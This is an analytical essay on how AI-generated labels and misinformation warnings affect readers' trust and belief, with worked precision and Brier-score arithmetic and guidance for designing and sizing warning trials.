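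Most experiments on AI labels use volunteers from online panels, who may know more about technology than other people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead tested 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, they read an article laid out like a BBC News page about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Half of them saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

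| Outcome | Effect of the AI label | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (5-point scale) | −0.163 | No (p < 0.001) |
| Interest in the policy (4-point scale) | −0.096 | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| Support for the policy (5-point scale) | −0.022 | Yes (p = 0.62) |
| Concern about online misinformation (5-point scale) | −0.014 | Yes (p = 0.74) |

The last result is fairly strong evidence that the label did not cause a wider loss of confidence in online news. The sample was large enough that the label is unlikely to have raised concern by more than about 0.07 points. General warnings about misinformation have sometimes made people doubt accurate news, but those warnings describe a widespread problem, while this label described one article.

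The researchers varied several things at once and tested every combination. One was whether the article was balanced or one-sided, which did not clearly change the label's effect on perceived accuracy. They also gave half the participants a short introduction to generative AI beforehand, expecting it to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Based on the published figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who got no introduction and by 0.08 among those who did. About half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the penalty may have been a reaction to something unfamiliar, in which case it has probably shrunk since.

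Wang and colleagues tested only one article, and much of it was argument, so a lower accuracy rating wasn't necessarily a mistake. Naming ChatGPT could also have let people's opinions of that product affect their ratings.

Other evidence supports the finding that AI labels rarely change anyone's mind about policy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages moved 1,601 Americans' views on several policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. The messages did so whether people were told that an expert AI model wrote them, told that a human policy expert did, or told nothing, and 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Unlike in Britain, the labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the messages were. But the American experiment had fewer than half as many participants as the British one,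 split among three groups, so it might have missed an effect as small as the one in Britain.

Labeling a misleading argument as AI-made may not protect readers from it. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI.

Some apparent distrust of AI may be a preference for people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged online comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human-written, 2.88 for those labelled as AI-written and 2.71 for those with no label. Trust did not clearly differ between the AI label and no label. An experiment that compared only the two labels would have suggested that the AI label greatly reduced trust, when in fact the human label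 had raised it. A preference for people doesn't explain the results for British readers or for headlines, because both studies compared labelled content with unlabelled content.

### Generated images and the claims they illustrate

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU whether they believed 24 social media posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with an image made by a person or by AI. The four combinations were equally common, so an image's origin didn't depend on whether the claim was true. One group saw no labels, one saw labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

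| Post | Belief in the claim when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | Lower |
| True claim, AI-made image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Higher |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images, compared with 82.1% when the images had no label. The labels also made people more likely to doubt true claims and to accept false ones illustrated with real photographs. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d' fell from 0.47 to 0.41, p = 0.046).

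People seem to have become less ready to believe posts with a label and more ready to believe posts without one. The measure c averages over all posts, so these shifts would cancel out, which would explain why c did not change. Researchers who test origin labels should therefore calculate the threshold separately for labelled and unlabelled content.

The greater belief in false claims with real photographs could be a form of the implied truth effect, if people assumed the platform would label anything false. Or the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as using a genuine photograph out of context. Altay and Gilardi found no such rise in belief for unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be limited to images.

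The mix of posts partly determined the outcome. Half the claims with AI images were true, so relying on the label could not help people judge whether a claim was true. It would help in a feed where most claims with AI images were false. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they wrote some by changing the captions of false posts. This shortage does not show that such claims are rare in real feeds, because fact-checkers mostly cover false claims.

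### Science posts on Chinese social media

An AI label made people believe false content less in the experiments on headlines and images, but more in an experiment in China. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight Weibo-style posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written the posts from articles debunking popular rumours; four gave the correct science and four repeated the rumours. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, had a red warning at the top that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

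On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Without the notice, people rated correct posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With it, they could no longer tell the two apart, and rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The label's effect depended on people's opinion of AI, at least for the posts about food. It raised the credibility of misinformation by 1.42 points among people with a fairly good opinion of AI and by 0.69 among people with a fairly poor one. It also lowered the credibility of correct posts more among people with a poor opinion.

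The researchers suggest that Chinese readers see AI as objective, which makes false claims seem more factual, but also as cold, which makes them value its explanations less. This is hard to accept as it stands, because seeming objective should help correct posts too. The notice may instead have made people less confident in their own judgement, so that they moved all their ratings towards the middle. That would bring the ratings of true and false posts closer together, much as happened here. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure confidence.

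The result is too large to be sampling error, but it depends on only four false posts, and 85% of the participants had a university degree. The study needs repeating with more posts, and in a country where people are warier of AI.

### Public bodies that use AI themselves

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on the effects of disclosing that a public health message was written with AI. When the message disclosed this at the start, people found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but their opinion of the institution did not fall. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, they thought the source much less trustworthy and less open. People who were never told did not suspect that AI had been used.

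An agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI is therefore taking a risk like that of a government issuing a false denial, though it is being less dishonest. The experiments on headlines suggest that an agency that does disclose it would lose less trust by explaining, where true, that staff decided what to say and used AI only to draft or polish the text. People objected mainly to content that they thought AI had produced alone.

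### Labels that are wrong

Platforms find AI-made content by asking users to declare it, reading data that AI tools attach to a file, or using detectors that look for traces the tools leave in the image itself. All of these methods miss some content. Users can lie, and a screenshot removes the attached data. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which the platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard markers of AI origin and 33% of a sample of deepfakes that experts had identified.

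A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is real. If one image in ten is AI-made and a platform labels a third of those, an unlabelled image still has about a 7% chance of being AI-made, compared with 10% for all images.

Platforms also label real photographs by mistake. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. Most participants in the image experiment expected people to lose trust in labels if they noticed such errors. But participants were poor at noticing them, and those who saw wrong labels still relied on them. In the group where a third of the labels were wrong, 53% thought that some human-made images carried an AI label, compared with 49% in the group where every label was right.

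If users can't spot the errors, a platform could tell them how often to expect one. In *Effect of AI Performance, Risk Perception, and Trust on Human Dependence*, 400 participants used a deepfake detector whose reported accuracy varied. They trusted it more when it had a lower false positive rate, meaning it wrongly flagged fewer real items, although their trust stayed low throughout. It makes sense to trust a detector more when it makes fewer of these errors, but this result doesn't show that the information helped anyone judge whether a claim was true.

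A vaguer admission of uncertainty may achieve less. In an experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer that a chatbot's training data were uncertain didn't significantly change how much they trusted the chatbot or believed its information about sunscreen. *The paradox of AI content labeling* found that an ambiguous AI label left people much less sure how a post had been made than a clear one did, but that uncertainty doesn't tell them how often the label is wrong.

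Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for experiments that tell people the actual risk of a wrong label. Researchers would have to choose carefully which number to show, because the false positive rate is easy to misread. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If half of all images are AI-made, 95% of its labels are right. If only one in ten is AI-made, that share, called precision, falls to 67%. A user who reads "5% error rate" will probably assume that 19 labels in 20 are correct, but in this second case a third are wrong. Telling her that two labels in three are correct would be more useful. She would still need to know that the label doesn't show whether the claim is true.

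## How designers can test whether a warning improves calibration

A detector that wrongly flags many true posts may help or mislead readers, depending on its precision (the share of flagged posts that are false) and on how far readers change their beliefs when they see a flag. Designers can use the Brier score, the average squared error of people's stated probabilities, to work out how precise the flags must be.

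### The break-even rule

Suppose readers give a flagged post a probability b0 of being true without the flag and a lower probability b1 with it, and let q be the share of flagged posts that are in fact true. For a true post, the flag raises the squared error from (1 − b0)² to (1 − b1)². For a false post, it lowers the error from b0² to b1². Averaged over all flagged posts,

change in Brier score = q[(1 − b1)² − (1 − b0)²] − (1 − q)(b0² − b1²) = (b0 − b1)(2q − b0 − b1)

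Lower scores are better, and b0 − b1 is positive, so the flag helps only if q is below (b0 + b1)/2. If belief falls from 50% to 30%, the flag helps only if fewer than 40% of flagged posts are true, so more than 60% of flags must be right.

| Belief without the flag | Belief with the flag | Precision needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 10% | 70% |
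| 90% | 70% | 20% |

The more seriously people take a warning, the more often it needs to be right. A reader's confidence in a flagged post should match the share of flagged posts that are true, so if flags are right 70% of the time, she should give the post a 30% chance of being true.

The rule assumes that readers start with the same belief in true and false posts, but most people can tell them apart to some extent. If a flag lowers belief in true posts from 60% to 40% and in false posts from 40% to 20%, the precision needed is 62.5%, so the rule is close enough for planning.

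### Ten thousand posts

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 posts, 2% of them false. The detector catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | False posts | True posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. If readers lower their belief in each flagged post from 50% to 30%, their Brier score on those posts worsens from 0.25 to 0.38. The correct flags reduce the total squared error by 28.8, but the 490 wrong ones increase it by 117.6. The flags would be worthwhile only if believing a false post did at least four times as much harm as doubting a true one. That may be true of dangerous medical advice, but the designer has to defend that judgement.

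The same detector could help a reader who knew the figures. She would start out 98% sure that any given post was true and lower that to 73% when she saw a flag, which would improve her score. If she dropped to 30% instead, the flag would make her score worse. A reader who starts at 50% greatly underestimates how much of the feed is true, and telling him so would improve his calibration more than any flag.

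Precision depends on how common the target is, as with the detector of AI-made images. Fact-checkers for Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* classified posts on public-interest topics in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. The table applies the example's detector to four of the platforms.

| Platform | False or misleading posts | Share of flags that would be right |
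|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1% | 15% |
| Instagram | 8% | 61% |
| X | 11% | 69% |
| TikTok | 25% | 86% |

The detector reaches 60% precision when about 8% of posts are false. But Science Feedback sampled topics such as health and the war in Ukraine. The share of false posts would probably be much smaller for a detector that also scans recipes and holiday photographs.

Tests on fact-checkers' archives overstate how often a classifier's flags would be right in an ordinary feed, because most claims in the archives are false. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a classifier built on GPT-5.4 mini recognised 92% of the false or mostly false claims in a PolitiFact dataset but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. About 95% of its flags on that dataset would have been right, but at the same error rates, only about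 4% would be right in a feed where 2% of posts are false. The exact rates are uncertain, because ordinary true posts are probably easier to recognise as true than the ones fact-checkers pick, and the study's results for a second cut-off are inconsistent with these.

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar figure for AI tools that check citations. If 2% of the entries were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. The ranking of tools doesn't depend on how common faults are, so a benchmark can still show which tool is best, though not whether it is good enough.

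### Checking precision before a trial

Before recruiting participants, a designer can estimate the warning's precision by having experts check a random sample of flagged posts. If 54 of 200 are false, precision is 27%, give or take about 6 points, and a trial of the warning would be premature.

Counting flags doesn't show how many posts are false. The example's detector flags 6.7% of posts when only 2% are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Here that gives (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%. The result is sensitive to small errors in these rates. A designer who thought the false positive rate was 4% instead of 5% would estimate that 3.1% of posts were false.

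A stricter setting could raise the precision of the example's flags above the bar. If the detector caught half of the false posts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the true ones, it would make 100 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, a precision of 67%. Staff could instead review all 670 original flags before readers saw them. If they kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 90% of the wrong ones, 162 correct and 49 wrong flags would remain, a precision of 77%.

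### Posts without a flag

Flags can also change what readers believe about the 9,330 unflagged posts. If the warnings made readers more doubtful in general, so that belief in each unflagged post fell from 50% to 49%, the total squared error would rise by about 94, more than the net 89 that the flags themselves added. If readers instead took a missing flag as reassurance and their belief rose by one point, the error would fall by about 92, offsetting the error the flags added.

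*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) simulates a setting in which 5% of news is misinformation, and people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. The paper reports that ending all belief in misinformation would improve the balance of accepted news only as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. By the paper's own formula, the equivalent rise is nearer 1.6 points, which is still tiny. A warning's largest effect could therefore be on belief in true posts that carry no warning, and a trial that leaves those posts out would miss it.

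### A trial, step by step

*Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) reviews how researchers evaluate warnings. Most studies measured how accurate people thought a post was or whether they would share it, and there is no standard set of measures. The usual trust questions also don't distinguish distrust of the post from distrust of the warning. These measures are not enough for a trial that designers could act on.

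About a week before the first warning, designers can ask participants how much they trust the agency, AI systems and fact-checkers. The European Commission study asked about trust only at the end, when the warnings could already have changed it. Designers can also ask participants to estimate how many of 100 true posts and 100 false posts each labeller would flag, which shows whether they expect mistakes, indifference or concealment. Participants then rate some unlabelled posts as a baseline.

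To include enough distrustful people, researchers keep recruiting until about half of the participants distrust the agency. They also continue until about half distrust AI systems, because people who distrust one may trust the other.

Designers can randomly assign the participants in each trust group to four equal groups, which see no warning, an unsigned warning, a warning signed by an AI system, or a warning signed by the agency. The wording and the flagged posts stay the same, so the warnings differ only in their signature.

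**Show a realistic feed.** With 2% of posts false, a participant who saw 50 posts would meet one false post, so the trial needs several sessions. Over six sessions of 50 posts, the example's detector would produce roughly this mix:

| Posts each participant sees | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 279 |

Participants could rate only the 20 flagged posts, the false post that the detector missed and a random 20 of the unflagged true posts, rather than all 300. Researchers would then count each unflagged true post in the sample about 14 times, so that the score reflects the whole feed. The group without warnings would rate the same kinds of post. Each participant should get a different selection from a large pool, because results that depend on four or five posts may not hold for others.

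Designers can ask participants to state the chance that each post is true, from 0% to 100%. The main result is the weighted Brier score. Discernment and response bias help explain any change in it.

After the fourth session, designers tell a random half of the people in each warned group that the labeller flagged a true post. The other half see the same flag but aren't told it was wrong. The last two sessions show whether learning of the error weakens the effect of later warnings, including correct ones.

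Three weeks after the last session, all participants rate new posts and answer the trust questions again. Researchers then tell them which flags were wrong, because the trial has deliberately misled them about some true posts.

Researchers should also track who drops out of the study. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 85% of people given the long briefings on persuasion finished, compared with 92% of the other participants. If distrustful people leave because the warnings annoy them, the results will overstate how acceptable the warnings are.

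The designer should decide before the trial how much lost belief in true posts is tolerable. Guo and colleagues set their limit at 0.3 standard deviations. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that limit allows a change of 6 points. In the example, a fall of one point across the feed did more harm than the flags did. A limit that suits a short briefing is far too loose for warnings that millions of people see every day.

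### How many people the trial needs

A trial big enough to show that a warning works on average is usually too small to show whether it works less well on distrustful people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic. Researchers estimate the average effect by comparing two halves of the sample, but to estimate how the effect differs between trusting and distrustful people, they have to compare four quarters, which doubles the standard error. If that difference is also half as large as the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it as reliably takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

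For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold for significance, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors. With two equal trust groups, two versions of the warning and a standard deviation of σ, the number of people needed is

average effect: N = (2.8 × 2σ / effect)²

difference between groups: N = (2.8 × 4σ / difference)²

Suppose the standard deviation of belief ratings is 20 points and the warning lowers belief in false posts by 5 points on average. About 500 people are enough to detect that effect. The number needed to detect a difference in the effect between the groups depends on how large the effect is in each group.

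| Effect on trusting people | Effect on distrustful people | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | 8,030 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 2,010 |
| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | 500 |

The second row, where distrustful people show half the average effect, is closest to what Martel and Rand found for labels. Researchers should recruit distrustful people deliberately, because a sample that mirrored a population in which 20% were distrustful would need 3,140 people in this case instead of 2,010.

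With 500 people and the split in the first row, the trial would have only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. A significant result would overstate the true difference more than threefold on average.

The full trial has four versions, so it needs about 4,020 people, based on the second row. Correcting for three comparisons with the group that sees no warning raises this to about 5,360. If a quarter of participants leave before the follow-up, researchers need to recruit about 7,150. The signature probably has a smaller effect than the warning itself, so reliably comparing the AI's name with the agency's could require even more people.

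A comparison of two versions would need about 9,900 people to show that belief in true posts has not fallen by even one point. Adjusting for the baseline ratings would reduce this to about 5,050 people if ratings before and after the warnings have a correlation of 0.7. A small agency can't afford a trial that large, but a platform could run one on a tiny fraction of its users.

### What simulated participants can do

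Designers could also ask a language model to answer as thousands of different people, which would cost much less, but these simulated participants are least reliable on the questions the trial is meant to settle.

Simulated participants tend to react too strongly. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefing to real people and to GPT-4o-mini, which answered as people with detailed profiles. The gap between belief in true and false claims grew by 1.29 points among the simulated participants and by 0.23 points among the real people.

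Simulations can also predict backfire that doesn't occur among real people. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a model rewrite headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning outlet, to make conservatives more receptive. Replacing charged words with milder ones had no effect on 176 Republicans, but it had robust effects on participants simulated by six models. A deeper rewrite did increase conservatives' trust. Three of the models wrongly predicted that this rewrite would backfire among liberals, and all six wrongly predicted that it would work better on people who identified strongly with their political group. A designer who relied on these simulations would have adopted the ineffective word replacement and worried needlessly about liberals' reactions to the deeper rewrite.

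Simulating people with language models may exaggerate the role of distrust. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave language models the profiles of people from three surveys in the United States and South Korea and had them judge false claims. The models' answers correlated modestly with those people's own, but the models relied too much on attitudes and behaviour and mostly ignored whom people talked to. Among the real participants, the full profiles explained only 4% to 23% of the variation in belief and sharing. If a profile includes distrust of the government, a model will probably make that person's reactions too predictable.

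Even a close match with human results can be weak evidence that a model predicts people's responses well. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if the data showed it to be within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but a rule that always predicted no effect would have matched 42 of those 58 because the human effects were so small. GPT-4 did have some skill, since it matched 16 effects that the rule missed and chance alone would have produced one or two such matches.

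Newer models can instead underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues found that a message about other people's views on climate change shifted real participants' beliefs about those views by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the beliefs of participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 0.065. So designers can't correct simulated results by dividing them by a fixed number. Because warnings usually have small effects, designers validating a simulation should first check how accurate a prediction of no effect would be.

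Simulated participants are more useful for finding bad questions. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that has 50 simulated people work through a draft survey, then searches their reasoning for different readings of the same question. One draft asked how much people trust scientists to provide accurate information. A scientist would be rating colleagues, while someone who thinks science has become political would be answering about politics, yet both might choose the same number. The simulated answers don't need to be realistic, because the researcher only has to learn that a question has two plausible meanings. In the warning trial, this check could show that people might read "Do you trust this label?" as asking about the agency, the detector or the verdict on one post.

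### Decision rules

Precision comes first because reasons and a trusted signature also make wrongful flags more persuasive. The last column distinguishes researchers' observations from inferences based on the break-even rule.

| What the designer finds | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flags clear the break-even bar in every trust group, and the weighted Brier score improves | Ship | Derivation, confirmed by the designer's own trial |
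| Readers react more strongly than the precision justifies | Reword | Derivation; some evidence that wording matters |
| Flags are accurate, but distrustful people ignore them | Add reasons | Evidence, mostly from correct warnings |
| Flags carry information, but too many are wrong to call posts false | Show uncertainty | Derivation; mixed evidence on how people react |
| The unsigned warning works on distrustful people, but the signed one doesn't | Change the signatory | Indirect evidence |
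| Precision stays below the bar, or almost nobody has seen the claim | Stay silent | Derivation |

Before releasing a warning, the designer should check separately for each group whether enough flags are right to improve calibration. Suppose 65% of flags are right. Distrustful people whose belief in a flagged claim falls from 50% to 45% end up better calibrated, because a change that small requires only 52.5% of flags to be right. Trusting people whose belief falls from 50% to 10% end up worse calibrated, because their larger change requires 70%. An average over both groups could hide the harm to the agency's supporters. The designer should also not release the warning if one revealed error makes people ignore later warnings that are correct.

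In that case, rewording the notice to make it milder could help the trusting group. If it lowered their belief only to 30%, the precision they need would fall to 60%. The experiments on AI labels support this idea, because readers lost less trust when a label explained that AI had only polished a text. But the experiments don't show which words would produce a particular change in belief, so each wording needs its own test.

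He and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fact-checks were more effective when they gave more detail or explained how the labeller reached its verdict. But causal explanations backfired among political cynics in Hong Kong and the Netherlands, so a short piece of evidence that people can check, such as the colour of a real ballot envelope, is a safer start than a long argument.

Designers can state a warning's uncertainty in the notice itself. In the 10,000-post example, an accurate notice would say that about one in four posts carrying it is false. Some detectors already give a probability for each text, and *FakeSpotter* (2026) reports that its probabilities matched the outcomes reasonably well on test data. Designers need to adjust such probabilities to the share of false posts in the feed. If they tuned a detector on texts half of which were false, its "90% likely to be false"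 would mean only about 16% in a feed where 2% of posts are false. Readers may also not treat uncertainty as neutral, as their reactions to chatbots' "unverifiable" verdicts showed.

Designers can test whether a warning works better when someone other than the agency signs it. The best evidence for this change comes from the election corrections by Republican politicians and judges. Horne's findings on AI labels also support it, but those labels appeared only on false posts. The new signatory must have checked the claim, because if the agency still decides and only removes its name, critics could rightly accuse it of concealment.

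The rule of showing readers no warning when its precision would be low rests on arithmetic, because no experiment has compared silence with a warning of known low precision. Staff can still use the detector to find false posts. In the example, staff who checked the 670 flagged posts would find 180 of the 200 false ones without reading the other 9,330 posts, and could then label only those they had confirmed were false.
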